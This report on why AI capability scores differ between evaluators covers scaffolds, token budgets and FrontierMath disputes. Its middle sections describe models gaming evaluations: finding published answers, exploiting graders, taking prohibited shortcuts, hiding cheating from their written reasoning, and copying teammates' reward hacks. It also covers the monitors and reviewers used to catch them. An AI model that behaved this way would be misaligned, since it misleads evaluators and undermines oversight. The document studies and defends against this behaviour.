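The best scaffold depends on the model and the benchmark. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks. On a set of web-browsing tasks, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark also beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on a test of reproducing scientific papers and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. An evaluator that uses one scaffold for every model will therefore underestimate some models more than others,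 even though using the same scaffold seems fair.

Prompt wording matters less on simple tests. Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling settings on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much.

Evaluators often access a model through a provider, a company that hosts it, and a fault on the provider's side can lower the score without the evaluator knowing. Epoch AI ran the GPQA Diamond questions on several open models through different providers and found that results differed between providers for every model. Some providers rejected requests, returned empty replies or cut answers off before the maximum length they advertised. One provider did not receive the setting for reasoning effort, so the model performed the same at all three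 levels.

Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, though it normally clears such errors before publishing a score. Providers had more trouble with a recently released model than with established ones, which is awkward for evaluators because they want to test new models as soon as they appear.

Faults of this kind lower scores, but some of the affected tasks would have failed anyway. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and colleagues also used an automated reading of run records and found a crashed browser, a missing file or a similar obstacle in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks. An experiment by Anthropic shows that it would be wrong to count all of those tasks as successes.

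Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same scaffold and tasks but six allowances of memory and processing power. The strictest setting enforced the benchmark's recommended amounts as hard limits and shut down any task that exceeded them, even for a moment. The most generous setting had no limit.

Tripling the allowance cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the score changed by no more than noise because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Raising the allowance further cut infrastructure failures by only another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4. The extra memory let the model install large software packages and run demanding tests, and so solve tasks in new ways. The total gain from the strictest setting to the most generous was 6 points.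 On SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory, five times the memory added only 1.5 points.

A budget should therefore specify the machine as well as the number of tokens. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of score gaps below 3 points on such benchmarks unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

### The FrontierMath discrepancies

The best-known disagreements between a developer and an independent evaluator concern FrontierMath in early 2025. The models are long out of date, but the cases show how hard it can be to explain why two scores differ. OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini, while Epoch AI reported 11%. OpenAI announced just over 25% for the larger o3 in December 2024 (Fortune, 2025), and Epoch AI found about 10% the following April.

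Epoch AI only partly knew OpenAI's methods. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay from the time, Epoch suggested three possible reasons for the gap on o3-mini: a more powerful scaffold, more computing power, or a different set of problems.

The choice of problems probably explains little of the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved more than 28% of the hardest tier, well over twice Epoch AI's result on the full benchmark. If the gap came from OpenAI testing easier problems, its score on the hardest ones should have been much closer to Epoch AI's.

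There is better evidence that tools and computing power move scores. OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored 20% with eight tries and 32% with a Python tool. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, examined the records of the high-scoring run and commented under the essay that they were extremely long. The model used the extra length to catch its mistakes and backtrack until it found a solution it was confident in. This looks like a real difference in elicitation.

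But Glazer was also fairly sure that the public had no way to get that performance from the model. Another commenter thought that OpenAI had probably tested its best internal version. If so, Epoch AI's 11% for the public model and OpenAI's 32% for an internal version may have been equally good measurements.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model from the December preview and had less computing power available to it. ARC Prize, a non-profit, had tested both models on its own puzzle benchmark, ARC-AGI-1. The preview scored 76% with low computing power and 88% with high, while the released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. ARC Prize ran all these tests, so a difference between evaluators cannot explain the drop. The preview had also trained on much of the benchmark's public data, so the comparison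 probably overstates the difference in ability.

Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, notes that FrontierMath also contained a different number of problems by April. Dataconomy adds two details that make the dispute look smaller. OpenAI's research chief had attributed the 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings", and OpenAI had also published a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's.

Scores may also be inflated. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI held back. Outsiders therefore can't assume that OpenAI's scores were not inflated, though the access doesn't show that they were.

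The argument for the higher score holds only if both organisations tested the same model. They did not for o3, and they may not have for o3-mini, so neither gap is a reliable estimate of how far Epoch AI fell short.

Published work often omits such details. The *Frontier Lag* audit found that only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models disclose whether the researchers switched reasoning on.

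### Agreement on GPQA Diamond

On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, the same kind of comparison found little disagreement. Epoch AI took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the published score with its own. Seven of the published scores came from the developers, and the eighth, for Mistral's model, came from an outside evaluator whose result Mistral had endorsed. All eight were within one standard error (2 to 3.2 points, depending on the model) of Epoch AI's result. For example, OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI found 84.5%.

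Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, by 0.4 to 2.8 points, and two were lower, by 0.2 and 2.7. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, six or more would favour the developers about 14% of the time, so these scores are weak evidence of a small advantage for developers and no evidence of a large one.

The test was lenient. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so much of the standard error comes from which ones were included, but Epoch AI and the developers all used the same set. A developer could have gained two or three points from better elicitation without anyone noticing, though a gap of 21 points, like the one for o3-mini, would have been obvious.

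GPQA Diamond's format helps explain the agreement. A model answers each question in one go, without tools or a program that has to keep working for hours, so one evaluator has little chance to get more out of the model than another.

### When more effort does not help

Several studies have found equal or lower scores after an increase in effort. Kapoor and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort, or none and high, for four models across various benchmarks and scaffolds. In 21 of 36 combinations, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. The abstract's claim that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs is too strong, because the 21 include ties. The high setting was also modest. For Anthropic's models it meant 4,096 reasoning tokens, about a quarter of what McFadyen and colleagues later allowed for each step of a run.

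Newer models show similar reversals, but many of them may be noise. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models at different effort settings. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at its high setting and 73 at the next setting up, where it failed eight tasks it had solved at high and solved five it had failed. If each of those 13 tasks had been equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least that uneven would occur 58% of the time. The researchers ran each task only once per setting. When they ran another benchmark four times, they found reversals about as often as chance would produce them.

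*SWE-Test* (2026) reports how often GLM-5.1 found software vulnerabilities at low, medium and high effort. With feedback, the success rate rose from 25.0% to 28.3% and then 38.3%. Without feedback, it was 6.7%, 3.3% and 18.3%. The dip at medium effort may mean little, because it is the difference between four successes and two in 60 trials.

Other declines are too large to dismiss. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that high effort lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score by 3.7 points, while raising the scores of five other models by 2.7 to 5.7. On 28 tasks that required the model to notice a problem nobody had assigned to it, Kimi's pass rate fell from 52% to 27%. At high effort, it wrote 26% more text but used its tools 54 times per run instead of 89. It concentrated on the assigned task and read less of the shared workspace that contained the problem.

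Researchers can also design tasks on which longer reasoning reliably hurts performance. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents several such tasks, built because standard arithmetic benchmarks did not show the effect.

Testing a model at low reasoning effort can also hide most of what it can do. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro had to complete series of five tasks while its tools changed. It finished 10% of the series at its lowest reasoning setting and 90% at its highest.

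A real drop in score at higher effort does not lower a model's capability, but it can mislead an evaluator that reports only its most expensive run. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by starting each task at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only after a failure, which requires a reliable check of the answer. With this method, GPT-5.6-sol solved 88.6% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 83.0% at its highest setting alone, and at lower cost. Some of that gain came from having a second attempt. Higher effort can also raise a score for the wrong reason, since the same model looked up existing solutions more often as effort increased.

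Repeated runs also eventually stop producing new successes. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that, after 32 runs of GPT-5 on the benchmark, Epoch AI ruled out the possibility that another hundred would solve many more problems. Pooling more than 120 runs by various models and scaffolds, it estimated that the share of problems solved at least once would probably level off below 70%. Epoch AI later found errors in the benchmark, so some of the remaining problems may have been impossible to get right.

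The strongest evidence against large scaffold effects comes from METR. Critics had suspected that its general-purpose scaffolds understated what models could do with commercial coding products. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests this by comparing the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex with those from METR's own scaffolds.

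To judge whether the differences were real, METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat METR's simple scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat METR's more elaborate scaffold in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

This is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that changing the scaffold can shift GPT-5's score by 11 points. Epoch AI reported the largest difference it found between scaffolds, whereas METR had already paired each model with whichever of its own two scaffolds seemed to suit it better. Replacing a poor scaffold with a good one may raise a model's score a lot, while switching to another good one adds little. The commercial products may also have been at a disadvantage because their makers designed them for work alongside a person. In Codex, GPT-5 sometimes ended its runs by offering further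 help, although there was no user to respond.

### Which tasks produce one-sided disagreement

A low score is likely to reflect weak elicitation when a task takes a long time and the model can check its own progress. AISI combined its cybersecurity data with METR's software data and found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled human would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. If one evaluator allows 2.5 million tokens on tasks like these and another allows 50 million, the first evaluator's lower score is weak evidence of what the model could do with the larger budget.

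Elicitation effort moves scores least on short questions that a model answers in one go. On GPQA Diamond, the gaps between evaluators were under 3 points and neither evaluator was consistently higher, so a reader has little reason to prefer the higher score and can treat the evaluators much like two laboratories measuring the same quantity. The same is true of HealthBench if both evaluators count only a single answer.

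On software tasks, if two evaluators both use well-suited scaffolds and allow many millions of tokens, their scores should differ by only a few points, which noise or the size of the machine could explain. If one of them allows 1 million tokens or uses an ill-suited scaffold, a gap of 10 points or more is probably due mostly to that evaluator's weaker elicitation, provided that the other's successes are valid.

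How far elicitation moves a score can depend as much on what the grader checks as on the type of task. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tests models on building financial spreadsheets and grades both the numbers and 128 other aspects of quality. Numerical accuracy stayed largely stable across commercial scaffolds, but the overall pass rate did not. Two evaluators using different scaffolds could therefore agree on whether a model calculates correctly but disagree on whether its spreadsheets pass.

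An evaluator can look for signs that its score is too low by plotting the score against the number of tokens used. If the score is still rising at the token limit, a larger budget may raise it further. METR saw such a rise for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and increased the budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, but the time horizon barely changed.

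## Ways a high score can be wrong

In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in the time a skilled human would need, that the model could complete half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success (METR, 2026).

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In some runs, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

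| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The scoring rule matters so much because of how a time horizon is calculated. METR fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks. If each doubling in length cuts the odds of success by the same factor, the curve crosses 50% at about 11 hours. Now suppose that counting cheating as success raises the 45% to 67%. The odds then fall only from 4 to about 2 over the four doublings from 1 to 16 hours. At that rate, they reach 1, which is a 50% chance of success, after about eight doublings, so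 the time horizon is about 256 hours. Raising the success rate on 16-hour tasks by 22 percentage points has multiplied the time horizon by about 23.

METR also has few long tasks it can use to estimate the curve. Only five of the 228 tasks in its suite take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval.

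The rule also changes the model's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3-hour result roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, but a 270-hour result would be far above both. METR considers none of its figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

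### When inflation reverses the argument

Inflation has to reach a certain size before the lower of two scores becomes the better one. If noise is negligible, the higher score is farther from capability than the lower one exactly when

inflation A + inflation B > shortfall A + shortfall B.

The lower of two scores is the better estimate when their midpoint lies above the model's capability. Suppose capability is 50% and, without cheating, evaluator A would score the model at 45% and evaluator B at 35%. If cheating adds 10 points to A's score, A reports 55% and is still closer than B. If it adds 25 points, A reports 70%, which is 20 points too high, and B's 35% is closer.

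Small token budgets and unsuitable scaffolds can easily lower a score by 10 points or more, and scores can be inflated by just as much. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 23 capture-the-flag tasks from the Cybench benchmark. The models could search the web, and each attempted every task under three prompts. One prompt did not mention cheating, another told the model to solve the task legitimately, and the strictest threatened automatic failure for a list of prohibited actions. The researchers then checked the record of every run using an AI judge, a search for suspicious patterns and human review.

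Without a warning, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% with no sign of cheating. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks, only two of them cleanly. The average gap of 15 points probably overstates how much cheating raised the scores, because the researchers counted a run as cheating if the model searched for a published solution, even if the search found nothing useful. Some models may then have solved the task themselves.

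The results for Claude Opus 4.8 show how a higher total can be weaker evidence. The model passed 19 tasks without a warning and 14 under the strictest prompt. Only 8 of the 19 passes were clean, whereas all 14 of the others were. The researchers ran each task once per prompt and estimate that chance can move a result by about four tasks, so the strictest prompt probably did produce more clean passes, but the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

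### Answers found online or left in the environment

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where a model solves a task with information it would not have in the situation the test imitates. For example, a model asked to fix an old software bug may find the fix a programmer published years ago. Answers can also be in the test environment by accident. CAISI discovered that models had found one Cybench answer in a configuration file.

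CAISI looked for such cases by having AI reviewers search the records of its past evaluations, and people confirmed each successful case. On Cybench's 40 tasks, it found three cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 was the only model to succeed by reading a newer version of the code. It did so twice, which would add 0.4 points to its score.

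Other audits have found much more. Kouremetis and colleagues cite one that attributed 18–25% of Claude Opus models' successes on SWE-Bench Pro to answers in the code's stored history. If a model passes 60% of the tasks and a fifth of those successes are invalid, its score is inflated by 12 percentage points. Audit results depend partly on which models were covered, whether those models had search tools, and whether the auditors counted every suspicious search or only those that led to an answer.

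An evaluator can also block a likely source of answers and see how far scores fall. CAISI reports that when Scale AI, a company that tests models, blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance dropped by about 15%. Such a drop may overstate how much finding answers on the site had inflated scores if the site also had legitimate uses.

### Exploited and lenient graders

A grader usually checks a substitute for what the evaluator wants to know. On a software task, for instance, the evaluator wants to know whether the model fixed the bug, but the grader checks whether the code passes certain tests. CAISI calls it grader gaming when a solution passes the grader without doing the intended task. It found that o4-mini passed five of the 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks this way, which inflated its score by one point, and found no such cases for the four other models it checked.

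Score inflation can be much larger when a benchmark is small and several of its tasks have loopholes. On CVE-Bench, a model has to attack a server through a specified vulnerability. CAISI found several models that had produced the required effect by other means, and more than one had exploited the same tasks. CAISI's version had 15 tasks, so three with loopholes could raise a score by as much as 20 percentage points.

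A lenient grader can inflate a score even if the model does nothing wrong. Suppose the grader accepts a share f of wrong answers and the model's true success rate is c. Inflation is then

f × (1 − c).

If a lenient grader passes 10% of the tasks a model fails, a model that solves 10% of the tasks gains 9 points, while one that solves 90% gains only 1. The gap between the models therefore looks smaller than it is.

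Evaluators can detect lenient grading by having experts re-mark a sample of answers, or by submitting answers they know to be wrong. The risk of leniency is greatest when a second model grades open-ended answers. Kouremetis and colleagues cite an extreme case in which a "null model" that ignores the question scored 86.5% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark by exploiting the AI grader. If two evaluators use the same lenient grader, their scores may agree and both be too high.

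### Prohibited shortcuts

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of five models in its own cybersecurity evaluations. AISI defined cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. It used an automated monitor to read the records and compared the monitor's findings with cases that people had identified.

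All five models tried to cheat in some runs, at rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

The rate at which models attempt to cheat overstates how much cheating inflates their scores, because many attempts fail and some models would have solved the task anyway. If all of GPT-5.4's detected attempts had succeeded on tasks it would otherwise have failed, cheating would have raised its score by 14.1 points. The actual increase is probably much smaller. CAISI also found that attempts were far more common than successes. Every model it checked for guessing on Cybench had tried to guess an answer at least once, but none had guessed correctly. AISI staff review the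 records behind the institute's published capability results, and as far as the institute knows, undetected cheating has not raised them.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning often didn't help either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of the cases where it cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the cheating in 40%.

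Evaluators can also disagree about whether an action was cheating. CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the prompt doesn't explicitly forbid it. CAISI also found that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. Two scores for the same model could therefore differ because only one evaluator let the model look up the answers.

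### Test items in the training data

A model may have seen the test questions and answers during training. This is harder to detect than a web search, because a model that remembers an answer can still write a plausible derivation of it. The record of the run may then show nothing suspicious.

Evaluators can compare a model's score on exposed tasks with its score on similar tasks that the developer never had. Epoch AI's 50 held-back FrontierMath problems allow this comparison, but the sample is small. Suppose a model's true success rate is 30% on both kinds of problem, and the evaluator tests it on 50 held-back and 300 exposed problems. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of 7 points. A 10-point gap could therefore be due to chance, and real inflation of that size could easily go unnoticed.

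Training on the test also inflates the scores of every evaluator that uses those tasks. If it adds 15 points to both A's score and B's, the difference between them stays the same, so close agreement is no evidence that the training data was clean unless one of them used private tasks. With this inflation, the higher score is the more accurate one only if A's and B's shortfalls add up to more than 30 points, their combined inflation.

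### Tuning the procedure on the reported tasks

If an evaluator tunes its procedure on the same tasks it reports scores for, the score may rise partly because the evaluator picked the highest of several noisy results. Some of the gain may also be real but specific to those tasks. For example, advice to the model about a file format they use may not help on other tasks. If the score is supposed to describe similar tasks in general, this task-specific gain makes it too high.

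An evaluator can measure overfitting by tuning the procedure on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another, as NAAIMES recommends. If the final procedure gets 62% on the tuning tasks and 54% on the reporting tasks, the 8-point gap estimates the overfitting, and 54% is the score to report.

Splitting the tasks into a tuning set and a reporting set makes the final score less precise. Suppose an evaluator with 100 tasks uses 75 for tuning and 25 for reporting, which is within the range NAAIMES suggests. A success rate of 50% then has a standard error of 10 points, compared with 5 points if the evaluator reports on all 100. An 8-point gap between the two sets could be chance. The problem is worse for long tasks, which are expensive to build. METR has only five tasks of 16 hours or more, so the same split would leave it with one or two for the final score.

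The split also fails if the two sets are too similar. Bugs from the same software library may share a solution, so it is safer to put them all in one set. If an evaluator sees a disappointing final score and goes back to improve the prompt, the reporting set has become a tuning set, and the evaluator needs new tasks for a clean result.

### Why inflation grows with effort

Much of what evaluators do to avoid underestimating a model can also lead them to overestimate it. Web access lets a model read documentation, but also find published answers. A longer run gives it more time to work on the task, but also to come across a loophole. The evaluator that makes the most effort therefore has the most reason to check the model's successes.

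False successes accumulate especially easily when a model gets repeated attempts. Suppose a model cannot solve a task, but has a 2% chance of cheating successfully on each attempt. One attempt produces a false success 2% of the time, while 50 independent attempts produce at least one 64% of the time. If reviewers catch nine in ten of the cheats, 50 attempts still produce at least one undetected cheat about 10% of the time. If only some of a benchmark's tasks have loopholes, this inflation eventually levels off, because further attempts can't add false successes on the other tasks.

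Larger budgets also make longer and harder tasks worth attempting. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found cheating among apparently successful runs on its long tasks. It also found that models facing hard tasks routinely overstepped their limits to complete the tasks or appear to complete them. In the Cybench tests, Kouremetis and colleagues found that cheating began at all stages of a run. When the prompt contained no warning, the median starting point was 42% of the way through, so shorter runs would have prevented some of the cheating.

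When several copies of a model work together, cheating can spread from one to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents, which are copies of a model working autonomously. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

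After an AI reviewer rejected a cheat, other agents still copied it, and 34% of agents cheated. An evaluator whose scaffold gives agents a shared record may therefore need to remove cheats from that record as well as refuse to count them. The instructions in these experiments made passing the tests the goal, so the rates may be lower under prompts that prohibit shortcuts.

It is less clear whether cheating increases with capability. Neither AISI nor Kouremetis and colleagues found a trend, but CAISI cites an experiment with impossible tasks in which more capable models generally cheated more. AISI suggests that the details of a model's training matter as well as its capability.

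### Differences between models

Evaluators can't correct for cheating by subtracting a standard amount from every score, because cheating rates differ too much between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark that measures how often each of 20 models cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rates as 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

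Small differences in this ranking mean little because the estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The rates also do not measure how much cheating inflates scores, because Gray Swan counts boundary violations that might not raise a score, such as deleting another team's file to free up space.

A single model's cheating rate also varies widely between tests. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of AISI's runs. In the study by Kouremetis and colleagues, it tried to cheat on 56.5% of tasks when given no warning and on 8.7% under the strictest prompt. An evaluator therefore has to check its own runs for cheating, because a rate from another test may be several times too high or too low.

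### Checking the successes

The most general remedy is to read the records, but there are usually too many for people to read without help. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three AI reviewers receive the record, a list of known ways to cheat and the intended solution. Each rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports cases with an average of at least 5. Giving the reviewers the intended solution made them considerably more reliable.

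AI reviewers still miss a lot of cheating in long records. Kouremetis and colleagues found that theirs overlooked cheating in records of more than 100 messages, so they added the search for suspicious patterns. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, describes Meta's test of reviewers, built from 169 records of AI research agents. A record contained 264 commands on average, typically only one of them a cheat, and the reviewers had to find the exact command. The best model scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false alarms, and most models scored below 53. Deciding whether a run contains any cheating should be easier than finding the exact command, so these scores may understate how useful reviewers are.

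In the Cybench runs without a warning, 78 of the 506 attempts passed with signs of cheating. If reviewers caught 90% of these, the rest would inflate the average score by about 1.5 points. If they caught 60%, the inflation would be about 6 points, as large as many differences between evaluators.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable shortcuts into its tasks so that software, instead of reviewers, can record when a model takes one. The count is reliable for those shortcuts, but it cannot rule out that the model found another.

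Preventing cheating leaves fewer cases for reviewers to catch. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that CAISI now runs coding evaluations offline, and lets models in cybersecurity evaluations install software and visit approved sites. But a model may do less without the internet than it could for a real user who has it, so restricting access can push its score further below its actual ability.

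Adding a warning to the prompt takes almost no effort. In the Cybench tests, the number of passes with signs of cheating fell from 78 without a warning to 11 with the strictest one, although eight models still had at least one such pass.

Evaluators can also replay a success. In a capture-the-flag task, they can rerun the model's attack on a fresh copy of the target with a different hidden string. A real attack will find the new string, while an answer copied from a website will be wrong. For software, they can run the submitted code against tests the model never saw. Replay does not show who devised the solution, because a working attack that the model downloaded will also work again.

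Replaying the solution is different from asking the model to solve the task again. A model that solves a task in 20% of attempts would fail five new attempts in a row about a third of the time, even if its original success was valid.

### When review discards real ability

Counting every cheating run as a failure can make a score much too low, because a model may take a shortcut on a task it could have solved honestly. In the Cybench tests, the average rate of clean successes rose from 26.1% without a warning to 36.0% when the prompt asked for a legitimate solution.

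Claude Opus 4.8 is the clearest case. Without a warning, it passed 8 of 23 tasks cleanly. When told to solve the tasks legitimately, it passed 20 cleanly and none by cheating. An evaluator that used the first prompt and rejected every suspicious pass would have reported 35% for a model that scored 87% cleanly with one more paragraph of instructions. The unreviewed total of 19 would have been much closer to the 20 clean passes, but only by accident.

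When a model cheats, the run therefore doesn't show whether it could have done the task without cheating. Leaving such runs out can remove the hardest tasks from the test, as METR found, even though it might seem fairer than counting them as failures. Where possible, the evaluator should state the rule, close the loophole and run the task again. This costs more, but it gives a new result, so evaluators don't have to argue about how to score the old one.

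Reviewers can also mistake legitimate work for cheating. CAISI's AI reviewers raised false alarms on capture-the-flag tasks, where the hidden string can be in many places. Some of CAISI's rules had also been too broad. One prohibited models from looking up any information about a vulnerability beyond what they were given, although human researchers would often download the source code. A review should therefore look for unfair failures as well as false successes. AISI examined 6,390 records from its safety evaluations and found refusals and faulty tools, which can make a score too low.

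The claim about disagreeing evaluators should therefore be that the highest valid result, not necessarily the highest result, is the candidate for the most accurate measure of capability. For Claude Opus 4.8 on these tasks, that result is 20 clean successes. If one evaluator had reported the unreviewed 19 and another the 14 clean successes under the strictest prompt, a reader should have preferred the 14 until somebody checked the records behind the 19.

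## Older tests in which error runs mainly one way

Some physical measurements also err mainly in one direction. A patient can blow out less air than they could, and acid can leave part of a rock undissolved. Chemists can usually treat high and low results alike, but lung clinics, geochemists, software testers and researchers who try to fool image classifiers have long had to allow for one-sided error. Their rules differ mostly because only some of them can tell how much a weak test has missed.

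### Lung-function tests

Spirometry, the most common lung-function test, measures how much air a person can breathe out. The patient fills their lungs, blows into a measuring device as hard and as completely as possible, and then breathes in fully again. The two main measurements are the forced vital capacity (FVC), the total amount of air blown out, and the FEV1, the amount blown out in the first second.

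*Standardization of Spirometry 2019 Update* (Graham, Steenbruggen et al., 2019) is the American Thoracic Society and European Respiratory Society standard for this test. It attributes most of the variation in results to incomplete inhalation, blows that end too early and uneven effort. The first two make the FVC too low. A patient who misunderstands the instructions, or is unwilling to follow them, will usually also get a result that is too low.

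The operator's job is therefore close to what AI evaluators call elicitation. Graham and colleagues want operators to demonstrate the technique, say "blast" rather than "blow", and keep coaching until the patient has finished. They warn that a patient who looks comfortable has probably not filled their lungs. They quote earlier work on the need for "a motivated technologist to elicit maximum performance from the patient".

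Clinics report the largest FVC and the largest FEV1 from all acceptable blows, even if the two figures come from different blows. If a patient makes three acceptable blows with FVCs of 3.70, 4.31 and 4.40 litres, the clinic reports 4.40 rather than the average of 4.14, so the weak first blow does not lower the result.

The operator judges agreement only by the gap between the two largest values, which must be no more than 0.150 litres for anyone over six years old. Here it is 0.09 litres, so the operator can stop. If the gap were too wide, the patient would continue, though adults usually do no more than eight blows because tiredness makes further attempts less useful. The clinic also grades the session. An A requires at least three acceptable blows with the two largest within 0.150 litres, while a D requires only two acceptable blows and allows a gap of up to 0.250 litres.

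Blows made with full lungs and full effort vary less than half-hearted ones, so Graham and colleagues regard repeatable results as the best sign that a patient has reached their maximum.

A slow start to a blow can make the FEV1 falsely high, so reporting the largest value would be risky without a check for such errors. The device estimates when the blow began from the steepest part of the curve, but air exhaled before that moment still counts towards the FEV1. Graham and colleagues reject a blow if this early air exceeds 5% of the FVC or 0.100 litres, whichever is greater. For one patient in their examples, the limit was 0.225 litres, so a blow with 0.136 litres of early air was acceptable and one with 0.248 litres was not.

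They also exclude some higher values that come from a different procedure. Some patients breathe out more air if they ease off after about four seconds, but the blow is then no longer fully forced.

The recording can also show that a result is too low. If the patient breathes in noticeably more air after the blow than they blew out, their lungs were not full when they started, and the blow is unacceptable. The operator can also see whether the blow was complete. One sign is that the flow of air has almost stopped, with a change of no more than 0.025 litres in the last second. Another is that the blow has lasted 15 seconds. Graham and colleagues cite a study in which more than 95% of patients with obstructed airways finished within that time.

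The limit on how much two blows may differ is partly a convention. *The Practical Significance of Measurement Error in Pulmonary Function Testing* reports that it was 0.10 litres in 1979, 0.20 in 1995 and 0.15 in 2005, and finds no objective standard for choosing it. Stopping as soon as two blows agree may also hide how much a person's results vary. To test this, Therkorn, Toto and Falvo (2021), in *A comparison of alternative selection methods for reporting spirometric parameters*, had 130 healthy adults continue past the usual stopping point. Their results varied little within a session, but only 78 of them had valid data for every reporting method and both visits, and patients with lung disease might vary more.

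Taking the largest value works best within one session, where every blow goes through the same device. The standard allows a device to read up to 2.5% too high or too low. If a patient with a true FVC of 4.40 litres blew perfectly at two clinics, the results could still differ by 0.22 litres, with the higher one 0.11 litres too high.

### Rocks that acid does not fully dissolve

Geochemists have the same problem. In the 56th round of GeoPT, a proficiency test for laboratories that analyse rocks, 102 laboratories reported results for a powdered granite from Western Australia. One element they measured was zirconium, much of which occurs in granite as zircon, a mineral that resists acid. Many laboratories dissolve the powder in acid and analyse the solution. If grains of zircon survive, their zirconium is not measured and the result is too low.

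The International Association of Geoanalysts' *Protocol for the Operation of GeoPT Proficiency Testing Scheme* (2020) notes that incomplete decomposition always makes a result too low. It also gives the organisers a choice of ways to set the assigned value:

- If the results are roughly symmetrical apart from a few outliers, they use a robust average.
- If the results are less symmetrical but still have a clear centre, they may prefer the median.
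- If the results are skewed because of known technical faults, they may use the mode, the value around which the results cluster most densely.

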